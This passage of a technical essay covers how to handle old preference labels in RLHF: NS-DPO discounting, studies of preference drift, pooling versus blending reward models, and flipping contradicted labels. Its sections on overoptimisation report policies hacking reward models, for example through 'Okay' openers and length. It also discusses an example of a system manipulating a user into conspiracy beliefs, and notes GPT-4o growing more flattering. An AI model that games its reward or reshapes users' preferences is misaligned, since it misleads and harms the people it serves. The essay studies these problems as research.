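$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x, t) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1,t) - r(x,y_2,t)\big)$$

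The developer wants the reward at the current time T, but every label comes from an earlier time. Son and colleagues fit the current reward to all the labels and multiply each label's loss by a weight that shrinks with age:

$$L = -\sum \gamma^{\,T-t-1} \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c,T) - r(x,y_r,T)\big)$$

Here γ is between 0 and 1. Labels from the latest step, T − 1, have a weight of 1, those from the step before have γ, and so on. As γ approaches 1, the method turns into ordinary pooling.

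This loss could train a separate reward model, but the paper applies it to DPO, which trains the policy directly on preference pairs. Like CREAM, DPO uses the policy's own probabilities as an implicit reward.

To see where that reward comes from, take the policy that maximises the current reward minus a KL penalty of strength β. Its probabilities are

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y,T)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

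where Z(x) makes them sum to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives the implicit score described for CREAM, whose β log Z(x) term cancels within a pair. Substituting the difference between the two scores into the weighted loss gives non-stationary DPO, or NS-DPO:

$$L_{\text{NS}} = -\sum \gamma^{\,T-t-1} \log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

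The method differs from DPO only in the weight, so it takes no more computation. It does not forecast, so if the share of people who prefer brief answers rises steadily, its estimate always trails the true share.

A discounted label can still affect the policy more than a fresh one, because the size of each update also depends on how badly the policy currently predicts the label. With γ = 0.95, a label 20 steps older than the newest has a weight of 0.36. If the policy gets that label wrong by three points and a fresh one right by three points, the old label still produces an update about seven times as large.

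### How much history to keep

Most of the language-model experiments use γ = 0.95, which halves a label's weight about every 13.5 steps. The weights sum to at most 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 steps' worth of data, however long the history.

A sliding window is simpler than a discount. It gives full weight to labels from the last w steps and none to older ones. Christiano and colleagues used a sliding window for the Atari games, but measured it in labels instead of time, keeping only the latest 3,000. A window can remove whole subjects, such as poems, from the data. Under a discount, old labels on poems keep a small weight, and if no newer label contradicts them, they can still determine how the reward model scores poems, although training may take a long time to fit them.

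Both methods trade consistency for responsiveness. Suppose that 100 people label the same comparison in each round, and the share who prefer response A is near 0.5 but rises by 0.02 a round. The developer estimates the current share by averaging the last k rounds. One round's result has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5/100 = 0.0025, and averaging k rounds reduces this to 0.0025/k. But the average label is then (k − 1)/2 rounds old, so the estimate lags by 0.01(k − 1). The expected squared error is about

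$$\big(0.01(k-1)\big)^2 + \frac{0.0025}{k}$$

Taking the square root gives a typical error in percentage points:

| Rounds averaged | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With drift | 5.0 | 3.7 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 9.1 |
| Without drift | 5.0 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 2.2 | 1.6 |

When preferences drift, using the three most recent rounds of labels works best, and using ten is worse than using only the newest, although more history is always better if there is no drift. The best number of rounds also depends on how fast preferences drift and on the number of labels per round. It rises to 11 if preferences drift a tenth as fast, and falls to two if they drift at the original speed but each round has 1,000 labels.

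Under steady drift, a discount of γ gives the same error as a window of (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) rounds. The best window, three rounds, therefore corresponds to γ = 0.5, while γ = 0.95 corresponds to 39 rounds. With 100 labels a round, a 39-round window is ideal only if the share moves by about 0.03 percentage points a round.

When the labelling instructions change, the developer needs neither method, because they know the date of the change and usually which labels it affects. They can remove or re-collect those labels and keep the rest at full weight.

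### The regret bound

Son and colleagues prove a limit on NS-DPO's regret, which is the gap in expected current reward between the best policy and the one that training finds. With high probability, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the regret is at most of the order

$$d\; B^{1/2}\; n^{-1/4}$$

where d is the number of features that determine the reward, n is the number of labels, and B limits the total distance that the true preference parameters move over the whole period. Preferences may move gradually or all at once, provided that the total stays within B.

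The proof needs several assumptions:

- The policy is log-linear, so a response's probability depends on a weighted sum of fixed features.
- The features and the parameters have a limited size, and each set of preferences corresponds to one set of parameters.
- The developer knows B and sets γ = 1 − √(B/(dT)).
- Every time step contributes a similar number of labels.
- The starting policy's responses vary along every feature.

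A fine-tuned language model breaks the first assumption, because training changes its features as well as their weights. Few developers would know B either.

Halving the bound takes 16 times as many labels, compared with four times for standard methods that assume fixed preferences. If preferences drift and labels arrive at constant rates, the total drift B grows in proportion to the number of labels n, so the bound gets worse as the dataset grows. The bound shrinks towards zero only if B grows more slowly than √n. This makes sense because old labels, however many there are, cannot be used to determine how preferences have changed since they were collected.

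### Experiments with simulated drift

The first experiment closely matches the theory. It has 100 time steps with 20 labels each, 16 possible responses and eight features. The true preferences stay fixed for 33 steps, rotate gradually over the next 33, and then stay fixed again. Son and colleagues measured how often each trained policy's implied rewards predicted the preferred response at step 101, averaged over ten runs.

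Ordinary DPO did worst. NS-DPO's accuracy stayed above 80% for every γ from 0.5 to 0.97, a range that includes the value of about 0.94 given by the theorem's formula. A window of 33 steps, which covers almost exactly the final period of fixed preferences, reached similar accuracy but took more training steps. A window of ten steps took even more training steps, and windows much longer than 33 included conflicting labels and lost accuracy.

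They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on three datasets, again with 100 time steps and a test at step 101:

| Prompts | Source of the labels, early → late | Type of change |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, a set of general instructions (10,000 training pairs) | PairRM → ArmoRM, two public reward models | Sudden, at step 51, 66 or 81 |
| Anthropic's harmlessness data (15,000 training pairs) | ArmoRM's helpfulness score → its safety score | Sudden or gradual |
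| Questions from international opinion surveys (10,000 training pairs) | Answers from the United States → Germany, Japan or Brazil | Gradual |

The UltraFeedback experiments also varied the share of training pairs on which the two reward models disagreed, from 50% to 100%. NS-DPO stayed above 50% accuracy in every condition. When disagreement was strong and the switch came late, it beat methods that ignore dates by up to 20 points on the first two datasets. When the reward models disagreed on 70% of pairs or fewer, NS-DPO and DPO performed about equally.

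The weights explain most of this. If the switch comes at step 81, only 20% of the labels follow the current preferences, but with γ = 0.95 they carry 65% of the total weight. When the scorers disagree on every pair, 80% of the labels DPO trains on are wrong by the current standard, but NS-DPO gives those labels only 35% of the weight. After a complete reversal, it would take 14 steps for the new labels to gain a majority of the weight.

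NS-DPO also did better under gradual change. It beat DPO by more than 10 points on the harmlessness data, and scored above 60% on the opinion questions, compared with about 55% for methods that ignore dates. Adding the time step to the prompt, so that DPO could in principle learn how preferences varied with time, made no meaningful difference.

The results show that discounting works when preferences change a lot and the discount suits the change. They say little about how often either condition holds. The researchers selected survey answers on which the two countries differed by at least 20 percentage points, and a different country is only a stand-in for a later date. On the harmlessness data, they set γ from the date of the switch:

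$$\gamma = 1 - \frac{\log 100}{100 - t_{\text{switch}}}$$

For a switch at step 81, the formula gives about 0.76, which reduces the weight of labels from before the switch to 1% or less. Using the formula requires knowing the date of the switch, and a developer who knew it could simply delete the earlier labels.

The results were more encouraging in a test without drift, where NS-DPO matched DPO on UltraFeedback with one scorer throughout. Discounting with γ = 0.95 made the 10,000 labels about as informative as 3,850 equally weighted ones, but this did not visibly hurt performance. That fits Aouad and colleagues' finding that performance depends only weakly on the number of labels. However, Son and colleagues assigned UltraFeedback's labels to time steps at random, so old and recent labels covered the same kinds of prompts, which may not be true of a real archive.

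### Drift in real judgements

Measuring drift requires people to judge the same thing repeatedly over a long period. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, used data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous language models and choose the better one, call a tie, or vote that both are bad. They analysed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions never changed.

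For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month and averaged 17.1% over the period. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in both 2023 and 2024, and the share rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Controlling for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts barely changed the trend.

Individual voters who were active for at least a month became harsher by 1.90 points a month. Newcomers were also harsher from their first recorded vote, by 1.25 points for each month later they arrived. Chen and colleagues suggest that better models raised people's standards for all models.

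The ranking between models did not move in the same way. In 2024, when people cast 92% of these votes, the stronger model's share of decisive votes had a trend of 0.00 points a month. Over 7.4 months, the 95% interval for the total change ran from −1.9 to +1.9 points. (The share did fall during 2023, by up to 9.4 points, but on few votes and a small set of early models.)

This weakens the case for discounting, because reward models of the kind discussed here mostly train on choices between two responses, and those choices were stable. In the earlier calculation, preferences drifted by two points a round, which is close to the monthly drift in "both are bad" votes. With 100 such votes a month, the best window would be about three months. For the choice between a stronger and a weaker model, even drift at the edge of the interval would allow a window of about nine months, and zero drift would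 favour keeping everything. A system that trains on thumbs-up ratings or scores for single responses has more reason to discount its old records than one that trains on comparisons.

Preferences in individual comparisons could have drifted even though the ranking stayed stable. People could have come to prefer both friendlier and more careful answers, and the two changes could have cancelled out in a model's overall win rate. The public voting log contains no text, so it can't show whether preferences drifted.

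Chen and colleagues also tested a correction that keeps every vote. They estimated each month's drift from the votes on other models' pairs, then subtracted it from the votes on a given model's pairs. This reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A developer could do something similar by having people rate a fixed set of reference responses in every round and comparing new ratings with the ratings of that set. This works only when the drift is common to all responses, so it would not correct for a new preference for brief answers.

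Individual choices are less stable than the Arena averages might suggest. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They analyzed responses from 404 people who completed at least three sessions of 60 comparisons over up to two weeks. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session. People departed from their usual answer to these about 6 to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs.

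The researchers also fitted a model to each person's answers in each session. Agreement between these models fell as the sessions grew further apart, but the correlation was only −0.12. Most of the variation therefore did not follow a steady trend over time, so discounting labels by age would do little to remove it. For the least consistent group, a model trained on one session usually became less accurate on later answers, and the decline was significant for three of the four training sessions tested.

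### When labels have no dates

NS-DPO requires the date each label was given, which preference datasets often lack. Christiano and colleagues' stored triples had no dates, and the experimenters invented the dates for UltraFeedback. A developer who kept the labels in batches could use the batch number instead, but if the records have been shuffled and merged, the order may be impossible to recover.

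In a system like Anthropic's or Meta's, the newest labels are on the newest policy's responses, so discounting labels by age would also shift training towards those responses. Ackermann and colleagues' policy-based weights do this deliberately. Any improvement from discounting by age might therefore come from that shift, even if nobody's preferences had changed.

Some recent methods do not use the labels' dates. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) trains the policy for the worst case among preference distributions close to the recorded one. One version of the method measures closeness by Wasserstein distance and the other by KL divergence. This can protect against a moderate shift in any direction, including differences between regions or groups. But the training also guards against shifts that never happen, and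 a complete reversal of preferences would probably fall outside the range it covers.

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proposes including example choices in the reward model's input so that it can infer the current reward. Developers would update the examples instead of retraining the model. According to the paper's analysis, choices alone do not always identify the reward, but choices combined with people's response times do. Few stored datasets are likely to include response times, and someone still has to decide which examples are current.

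Language models do not reliably keep track of changes in a user's preferences. *HorizonBench* (2026) tests whether they can do this over a long history. All 25 models did worse on preferences that had changed than on those that had not, by an average of 2.7 percentage points. The most accurate model, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 20% for guessing.

Other researchers worry more about losing old preferences than about keeping them too long. *LifeAlign* (2025) fine-tunes a model on new preferences while protecting behaviour it learned earlier. The survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026) describes the approach as satisfying current preferences while penalising movement away from previously validated behaviour. This penalty works against a discount, which weakens old preferences. Both could be appropriate in one system, since a developer might want to discount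 last year's formatting preferences but not last year's judgements about dangerous requests. A single γ would discount both at the same rate.

### Whether the latest preference should count most

Discounting old labels assumes that newer preferences deserve more weight, and the kidney study shows why this is doubtful even over two weeks. Some participants based their later decisions on fewer facts about the patients. Keswani and colleagues note that these people might have worked out what mattered to them, or they might have been tired. A system should follow the later choices if the participants had worked out what mattered, but it should probably follow the earlier ones if they were tired.

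A later judgement deserves more weight when the person has learned something relevant. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to rate chatbot conversations straight away and again after doing something related, such as booking a trip. The researchers collected 71 follow-up ratings over two weeks. Trust changed significantly (p = 0.045), mostly downwards, and participants attributed their revisions to checking the results rather than to the passage of time. The study is tiny, and trust was one of six rated qualities, so the statistical result could easily be chance. But it suggests that a label made today by someone who has not checked the answer may deserve less weight than an older label from someone who has.

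The problem is harder when the system itself changed what people want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the standard model of reinforcement learning so that a person's reward function can change over time, partly in response to the system's actions. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob initially objects and values the first exposure at −100 points, but it turns him into a believer who values each further exposure at +100. If the system maximises Bob's satisfaction at each moment, converting him produces a net gain over three steps or more. If it maximises his final preferences, converting him can produce a net gain even in a single step.

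Ignoring Bob's later preferences is also unsafe. If he already believes conspiracy theories when the system learns his preferences, optimising for those preferences means keeping him a believer, even if he would otherwise have changed his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in, and they point out that periodically retraining the reward model may not end it, because Bob will keep asking for conspiracy theories. The new labels he gives under the system's influence then confirm the old policy.

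Discounting old labels could make things worse when the chatbot itself has changed what users prefer. If a chatbot flatters its users and they come to expect it, their new labels will favour flattery. With γ = 0.95, labels that are 50 steps older than the newest get only about 8% of the weight, yet they may be the only record of what people wanted before the chatbot influenced them. Losing such a check can affect a product, as when OpenAI's GPT-4o became more flattering after newer signals weakened an older one that had restrained flattery.

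Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which preferences a system should serve. The options include a person's preferences at each moment, their initial preferences, their final preferences, the preferences they would have developed without the system, and a single set that the designer judges correct. Every rule either encourages undesirable influence in some cases or makes the system so cautious that it often does nothing. Son and colleagues place NS-DPO under two of the eight rules. NS-DPO treats present preferences as correct, and because the finished model stays fixed, future users get a model trained on preferences from their past.

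Preferences that develop without the system are an appealing standard. A developer could try to estimate them by collecting labels from people who have never used it, but the Arena results suggest this would be difficult. Later newcomers to the site were harsher than earlier ones, perhaps because they had used similar systems elsewhere.

The most cautious of the eight rules allows a policy only if every version of the person would prefer it to a system that does nothing. For stored labels, a rough equivalent is to reward a response only when reward models trained separately on old and new labels both score it highly. This would stop a newly induced taste for flattery from overriding the old labels, but it would also block changes that people made freely and for good reasons.

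## Which strategy best limits overfitting to the reward model

Discounting old labels protects a reward model from outdated preferences, but it also leaves the model with less to learn from, and a policy can exploit a poorly trained reward model sooner. Pooling old and new labels gives the model more to learn from but exposes it to outdated preferences. Wolf and colleagues made the most direct comparison of how well these strategies limit overoptimisation. They ran four rounds of RLHF repeatedly, changing what carried over from one round to the next.

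### Three choices in every round

They varied three parts of the loop:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Labels for the new reward model | All rounds pooled; the newest round only; an equal sample from every round, with the total held at one round's worth |
| Reward for the policy | The newest reward model; the average score of all versions; the lowest score from any version; one model with averaged parameters |
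| Starting policy | The supervised model, trained only on example answers; the previous round's policy; an interpolation between earlier policies |

Interpolation averages parameters. If θ_k is the finished policy of round k, then round k starts from

$$\theta^{\text{start}}_k = (1-\eta)\,\theta^{\text{start}}_{k-1} + \eta\,\theta_{k-1}$$

With η = 1, each round starts from the previous round's policy. With η = 0.5, the fourth round starts from a mix of 50% the third-round policy, 25% the second, 12.5% the first and 12.5% the supervised model.

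The policy had 410 million parameters and the reward models had 70 or 160 million. In each round, a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and the policy then trained for 6,000 PPO steps. Most settings used eight random seeds, but the newest-only setting used four. One run of four rounds took about 35 hours on a single GPU, plus 18 hours of scoring by the gold model, which helps explain why the models are small.

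The KL penalty was very weak. At a strength of 0.0001, a policy at a KL divergence of 200 loses only 0.02 points of reward, so almost nothing except the reward model kept the policy from learning bad behavior.

### Pooling did best, with four times the labels

To compare three ways of choosing labels, Wolf and colleagues used only the newest reward model and restarted every policy from the supervised model. In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200 and ended below zero. By the fourth round, none of the three ways led to a collapse. Pooling gave the highest gold scores, most clearly at divergences between 50 and 200, and was already ahead in the second round. Gains flattened after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four, whichever options they chose.

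Pooling also used more data. In round four, its reward model trained on 4,000 labels, while the others trained on 1,000. Comparing sampling with newest-only is a fairer test of old labels because both use the same number. Sampling, which took 250 labels from each round, did slightly better than using 1,000 new ones. So with fixed preferences, an old label was roughly as useful as a new one, and most of pooling's advantage probably came from having more labels.

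With only 1,000 labels, Gao and colleagues' reward models barely beat chance, so extra labels may be unusually valuable in this range. This makes the result harder to apply to larger systems. Under Aouad and colleagues' scaling rule, quadrupling the number of labels raises the achievable gain by up to 10% when starting from 1,000, but by up to 6% when starting from 100,000.

The experiment may understate what old labels can contribute in a real archive. The algorithm uses the same instructions in every round, so old labels add response pairs but no new topics. Sampling each instruction exactly once made little difference.

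Restarting the policy is also a reason to keep early labels, because a restarted policy begins by writing the kind of responses that the first round's labels cover. A reward model trained only on the newest labels has learned mostly from the previous policy's responses, yet it has to guide the new policy all the way from the supervised model. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites earlier work in which reward functions learned during one policy's training failed to train a new policy from scratch. The paper's own repaired reward functions mostly succeeded at this in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic, but performance in the glucose task deteriorated when the new policy trained for much longer than the original.

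Wolf and colleagues also compared the distributions of proxy and gold scores, because averages can hide errors among the highest-scoring responses. They rescaled both sets to a mean of zero and a variance of one, then computed the maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero when two distributions match. With pooled labels, the discrepancy fell at first, then rose at high KL divergences, fastest in the first round. With newest-only labels, it stayed low throughout the fourth round, even though pooling produced better policies.

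Comparing the distributions of proxy and gold scores can miss serious errors because it ignores which response received which score. If the gold model scores three responses −1, 0 and 1, and the proxy scores them 1, 0 and −1, the distributions are identical even though the rankings are opposite. The trained policy's gold score is better evidence of overfitting.

### Blends caught up when reward models were larger

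With 70-million-parameter reward models, no method of combining versions clearly beat using the newest version alone. Averaging the versions' parameters made a difference only at intermediate KL divergences. With 160 million parameters, taking the average or the minimum of the versions' scores worked substantially better, and by the fourth round both methods performed nearly as well as pooling.

One possible reason is that each reward model in a blend needs to be reasonably accurate. Wolf and colleagues note that their reward models had learned from very different sets of responses, unlike those in Coste and colleagues' ensembles. If each version learned from one round's 1,000 labels, some probably scored the current policy's responses inaccurately, and a larger model may make better use of so few labels.

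The set-up may also have made the blends less effective. The formulas combine raw scores, which can distort the minimum, and the randomly initialised scoring layers may have made averaging parameters less reliable.

Even if pooling labels and blending scores gave equal quality, pooling would take less computation here. Training four pooled reward models requires processing 10,000 labels per epoch in total, compared with 4,000 for models that each use one round, which is a small amount of extra work. Blending requires running four reward models on every response the policy generates in the fourth round, and PPO generates far more responses than the store has labels.

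### Why a better reward model did not rescue the policy

The starting policy mattered at least as much as the labels. Wolf and colleagues trained reward models on data sampled equally from all rounds and continued each policy from the previous round. These policies overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered, with average gold scores no higher than zero in rounds three and four. With the same sampling, policies that restarted from the supervised model improved every round.

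Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure partly to falling entropy, meaning that after long training the policy writes a narrow range of responses. Suppose a policy gives either a plain answer, with probability p, or a showy one that the old reward model overrated. The new reward model correctly scores the plain answer higher by Δ. The gradient that raises the log-odds of a plain answer is then

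$$\Delta\, p\,(1-p)$$

At p = 0.5 this is 0.25Δ, and at p = 0.001 it is about 0.001Δ, so learning starts 250 times more slowly. If training used exact averages, the policy would eventually recover, taking as long as it took to fall under an equal and opposite reward gap. But training uses samples. If only one response in a million is now a plain answer, 200,000 sampled responses have only an 18% chance of including at least one. If none are sampled, the new reward model's scores for plain answers have no effect, however accurate they are. Restarting from the supervised model immediately makes plain answers common again.

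The KL penalty can worsen overfitting, because a policy that continues from its predecessor is usually penalised for moving away from it, even when that means unlearning bad behaviour. This effect hardly matters at the penalty strength Wolf and colleagues used, but it might at a normal strength.

Interpolation gave intermediate results. The average gold score rose steadily across rounds and improved with larger reward models, but seeds that had overoptimised badly did not recover. Wolf and colleagues think interpolation could match or overtake restarting after more rounds, because restarting discards useful learning along with bad behaviour. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) applies a related idea to DPO by merging current and past policies with learned weights. It uses the merged model as the next round's reference, whereas interpolation uses it as the starting point.

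These results also complicate Gao and colleagues' argument for retraining in stages. In their formula, dividing a fixed distance d into k stages gives an improvement of βd log k, so a second stage adds 0.69βd, a third 0.41βd and a fourth 0.29βd. These diminishing gains fit what Wolf and colleagues saw. But the formula describes a single policy that continues through all the stages, which was the worst option in Wolf and colleagues' experiment. It also assumes that adding stages makes each one shorter, whereas Wolf and colleagues gave every round another 6,000 steps. If each stage runs far enough past its own peak, a policy that continues through all of them accumulates the losses.

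### When continuing works

Continuing to train the same policy after replacing the reward model can work. In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained 1.7-billion-parameter policies for 600 steps against a reward model fitted to 3,000 comparisons, then switched three of them to better reward models fitted to 20,000 or 80,000 comparisons. With all three replacements, the gap between proxy and gold scores was smaller and the gold score was higher than for policies that stayed on the old reward model. The reward model fitted to 80,000 comparisons reduced the gap most.

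The recovery was incomplete, because formatting and length kept growing under every replacement. The policies also started in better condition than Wolf and colleagues' worst seeds, since the policies' responses still varied in ways the new reward model could score differently. The comparison was only with policies that kept the old reward model, so restarting might have worked better still.

Wang and colleagues also give a formula for how a feature of the responses, such as the number of headings, should change after the switch:

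$$\Delta s \approx \kappa\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{Cov}_x(f,\; r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}})\big]$$

Here f is the feature, s is its average, and κ depends on how long and how fast the policy trains. The covariance is taken over different responses to one prompt. For a yes-or-no feature that the new model scores Δ higher than the old one, the covariance equals Δp(1 − p), the same factor that slowed the recovery of plain answers. If every response has the feature, or none does, the predicted change is zero.

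A developer can compute this forecast before training by sampling about 16 responses per prompt from the current policy and scoring them with both reward models. In the three replacements, the forecast was right about all seven directions of change that it predicted consistently across policies, and it explained 66% of the standardised change. This is a good reason not to delete an old reward model as soon as its replacement arrives.

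A short trial run is a less reliable guide. When Wang and colleagues deliberately changed how much a reward model valued certain features, the ranking of those changes by proxy-gold gap largely reversed between steps 25 and 200, although the three real replacements kept their order.

Updating the reward model before the policy has moved far also makes continuing safer. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* with a 9-billion-parameter policy. Their periodic method pools all labels and restarts both the policy and the reward model after every 25,600 new labels. Their online method never restarts, but updates both models after each batch of 64 labels and does not return to earlier batches. Both methods did much better than one that collected all its labels on the starting policy's responses.

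Ordinary online training improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small constant ε to the training signal for a response:

$$P(y \succ y') - \tfrac{1}{2} + \varepsilon$$

Training pushes the losing response down as hard as it pushes the winning one up unless ε is included, which makes the upward push slightly stronger. This may be related to the instability that Sheng and colleagues traced to subtracting the average reward, although the two settings differ. The online method also keeps the policy close to a running average of its own past parameters, so frequent updating is only part of the explanation. A fixed simulated rater supplied the labels and judged the results.

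Other recent methods update the reward model continuously while the policy trains. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) does so by giving the reward model access to the policy's internal states. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) trains the reward model on groups of the policy's latest responses, then scores those responses with the improved model. Like the earlier methods that learn from unlabelled responses, neither replaces human labels.

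### Evidence from larger systems

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the healthcare company Sword Health, trained a 35-billion-parameter policy to act as a counsellor. This policy, too, overoptimised a retrained reward model. Under the original reward model, the share of replies beginning with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. The policy's score on an external counselling benchmark peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.37 by the end of training, while its reward kept rising.

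Baldo and colleagues then added about 15,000 pairs targeting the exploits they had found to the original set of about 30,000, and retrained the reward model on the combined data. The benchmark score again rose and then fell, and most of the exploits were new. Accuracy on held-out preferences, the usual test of a reward model, did not reveal the problem because it had barely changed, at 78.61% compared with 78.48% before.

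This is a weaker test of pooling than it seems, because the new pairs were labelled using the original reward model rather than fresh human judgements. The preferred response in each pair had to score in the top quarter under that model and show none of the listed habits. Such labels can correct those habits, but they otherwise carry over the original model's scoring.

The paper's own remedy leaves the reward model unchanged. Every five steps, a language model reads a sample of responses and can add to a list one habit that the reward model seems to reward. A judge then deducts half a point for each listed habit in a response. With these penalties, the benchmark score peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80. The penalties also improved results with the retrained reward model, so the two remedies can be combined.

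The appearance of new exploits fits a theoretical point in Wolf and colleagues' appendix. They call a reward model performatively stable if retraining it on the responses of a policy optimised against it leaves it unchanged. Repeated retraining reliably converges to a stable model only under strict conditions, including that small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the policy's responses. PPO generally violates this condition, so further retraining may keep replacing old exploits with new ones.

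The longest record with real annotators comes from Meta. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of a model behind social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They pooled labels from all batches, used 70-billion-parameter reward models, and began training from a Llama 3.1 checkpoint, which is close to the combination that did best in Wolf and colleagues' experiment. For three batches from late 2024, they report the reward model's accuracy before and after the batch joined the pool:

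| New batch | Complete conversations, before → after | Live conversations, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| October | 57.2% → 72.1% | 50.3% → 64.4% |
| November | 55.7% → 72.5% | 51.0% → 62.8% |
| December | 61.9% → 74.2% | 54.6% → 66.9% |

In live conversations, where annotators chatted with the model themselves, the existing reward model was little better than chance on each new batch. Pooling the new labels with the old ones fixed much of this without making the reward model noticeably worse on old batches. On September's complete conversations, accuracy rose slightly, from 72.5% to 74.2%. Nie and colleagues credit the labelling guidelines, which they kept nearly constant to prevent one source of drift between old and new labels.

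Old prompts were less useful than old labels. Nie and colleagues trained two policies from the same checkpoint, one on prompts from the latest version's conversations and one on prompts from earlier versions. The policy trained on the latest prompts did 10.6% better on their measure of how deeply users engaged.

Pooling and a common starting checkpoint did not prevent overoptimisation at Meta either. One reward model scored version 12 above its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons on user conversations, but another did so in only 43.7% of comparisons on internal conversations. Depth of engagement fell by 2.9% when version 12 reached users. The team then treated any win rate above 65% as a warning, and the next three versions improved again. These results support pooling only as a workable practice, because there was no control group and engagement is a questionable measure of quality.

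### What would decide between pooling and blending

All of the simulated comparisons use a fixed standard of quality, so their old labels never become wrong. If preferences had instead reversed after Wolf and colleagues' second round, two-thirds of the pooled labels would be wrong by the new standard in round three, and half in round four. An equal average of four reward models, each trained on one round, would be split evenly between the old and new standards, so blending helps only if it favours recent versions. Using only the newest labels, which performed worst in the actual experiment, would give correct labels from round three onwards. Discounting older labels, as in NS-DPO, would fall between pooling and using only the newest labels.

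Their experiment also has no bearing on re-scoring, because PPO is an on-policy algorithm and left no stale scores to replace.

To choose between pooling and blending, researchers would first need to separate the value of old labels from the value of having more labels. They could train one group of policies against a reward model fitted to the whole pool, and another against a reward model fitted to the same number of labels, all from the latest round. Two more groups could train against blends, one combining reward models trained on single rounds and the other combining successive reward models trained on the growing pool. Researchers would need to centre each model's scores before blending them, and fit the blend weights to fresh labels. Every policy would restart from the supervised model so that damage from earlier rounds did not obscure the comparison.

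Half of the runs would keep one gold model throughout. The other half would switch after round two to a second gold model that disagrees with the first on a known share of pairs, as in Son and colleagues' experiments. Reward models should range from 160 million parameters to several billion, because the gap between pooling and blending had nearly closed for the largest models Wolf and colleagues tested.

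The most informative comparison would be between the newest pooled reward model and a blend of successive pooled models, since both use the same labels. If the blend gave higher gold scores at the same KL divergence, the old reward models would be worth keeping as well as their labels. Otherwise, a developer could keep the labels and stop using the old models in training. The runs with a switch in preferences would show how large the change must be before a reward model trained on only the newest labels outperforms both.

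## When a new score contradicts an old label, which is wrong

Each new reward model will contradict some of the old labels a developer has kept. Re-scoring a replay buffer does not settle these conflicts, because it changes the scores but not the human labels. The developer can keep a contradicted label, flip it, soften it so that training treats it as less certain, drop it, or ask a person again. In the running example, suppose the store holds one person's label preferring A to B, but version 2 of the reward model scores B 0.8 points higher than A.

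### The condition for flipping

Let e be the share of labels that are wrong and s the share of pairs that the scorer ranks wrongly, and assume that the two kinds of error are independent. With only two possible answers, the label and the scorer disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. The label is the wrong one with probability e(1 − s), and the scorer with probability s(1 − e), so

$$P(\text{label wrong} \mid \text{disagreement}) = \frac{e(1-s)}{e(1-s)+s(1-e)}$$

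If the old labels have an error rate of e = 0.25, the new scores have an error rate of s = 0.30, and the errors are independent, then a label that the new score contradicts is wrong with probability 0.175/(0.175 + 0.225), or 0.44. Flipping such labels would do more harm than good. If s falls to 0.15, the probability that the label is wrong rises to 0.65.

The probability exceeds one half exactly when e is larger than s, because flipping every contradicted label makes the labels match the scorer's rankings and changes their error rate from e to s.

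Neither rate can be observed directly, but agreement between people gives an estimate of e. If two people err independently at rate e, they agree on a fraction 1 − 2e(1 − e) of pairs. Anthropic's researchers agreed with crowdworkers about 63% of the time, which implies e ≈ 0.25. OpenAI's labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which implies e ≈ 0.16. In *TaP* (2025), human annotators agreed on nearly 80% of 300 sampled pairs, which implies e ≈ 0.11.

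If errors are independent, the scorer agrees with held-out labels at a rate of 1 − e − s + 2es, which exceeds the agreement rate between two people only if s is below e. Under this assumption, flipping every label the scorer contradicts makes sense only if the scorer agrees with held-out labels more often than people agree with each other. A scorer with 70% accuracy would pass this test against the 63% figure but fail it against the other two.

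A developer can do better by considering how far the scorer puts the rejected response ahead. If a well-calibrated scorer gives a probability q that the rejected response is better, the label is probably wrong once q exceeds 1 − e, where e is the label error rate. With e = 0.25, this requires a lead of about 1.1 points. Version 2's lead of 0.8 points gives q = 0.69, and combining this with the label leaves a 0.43 chance that the label is wrong.

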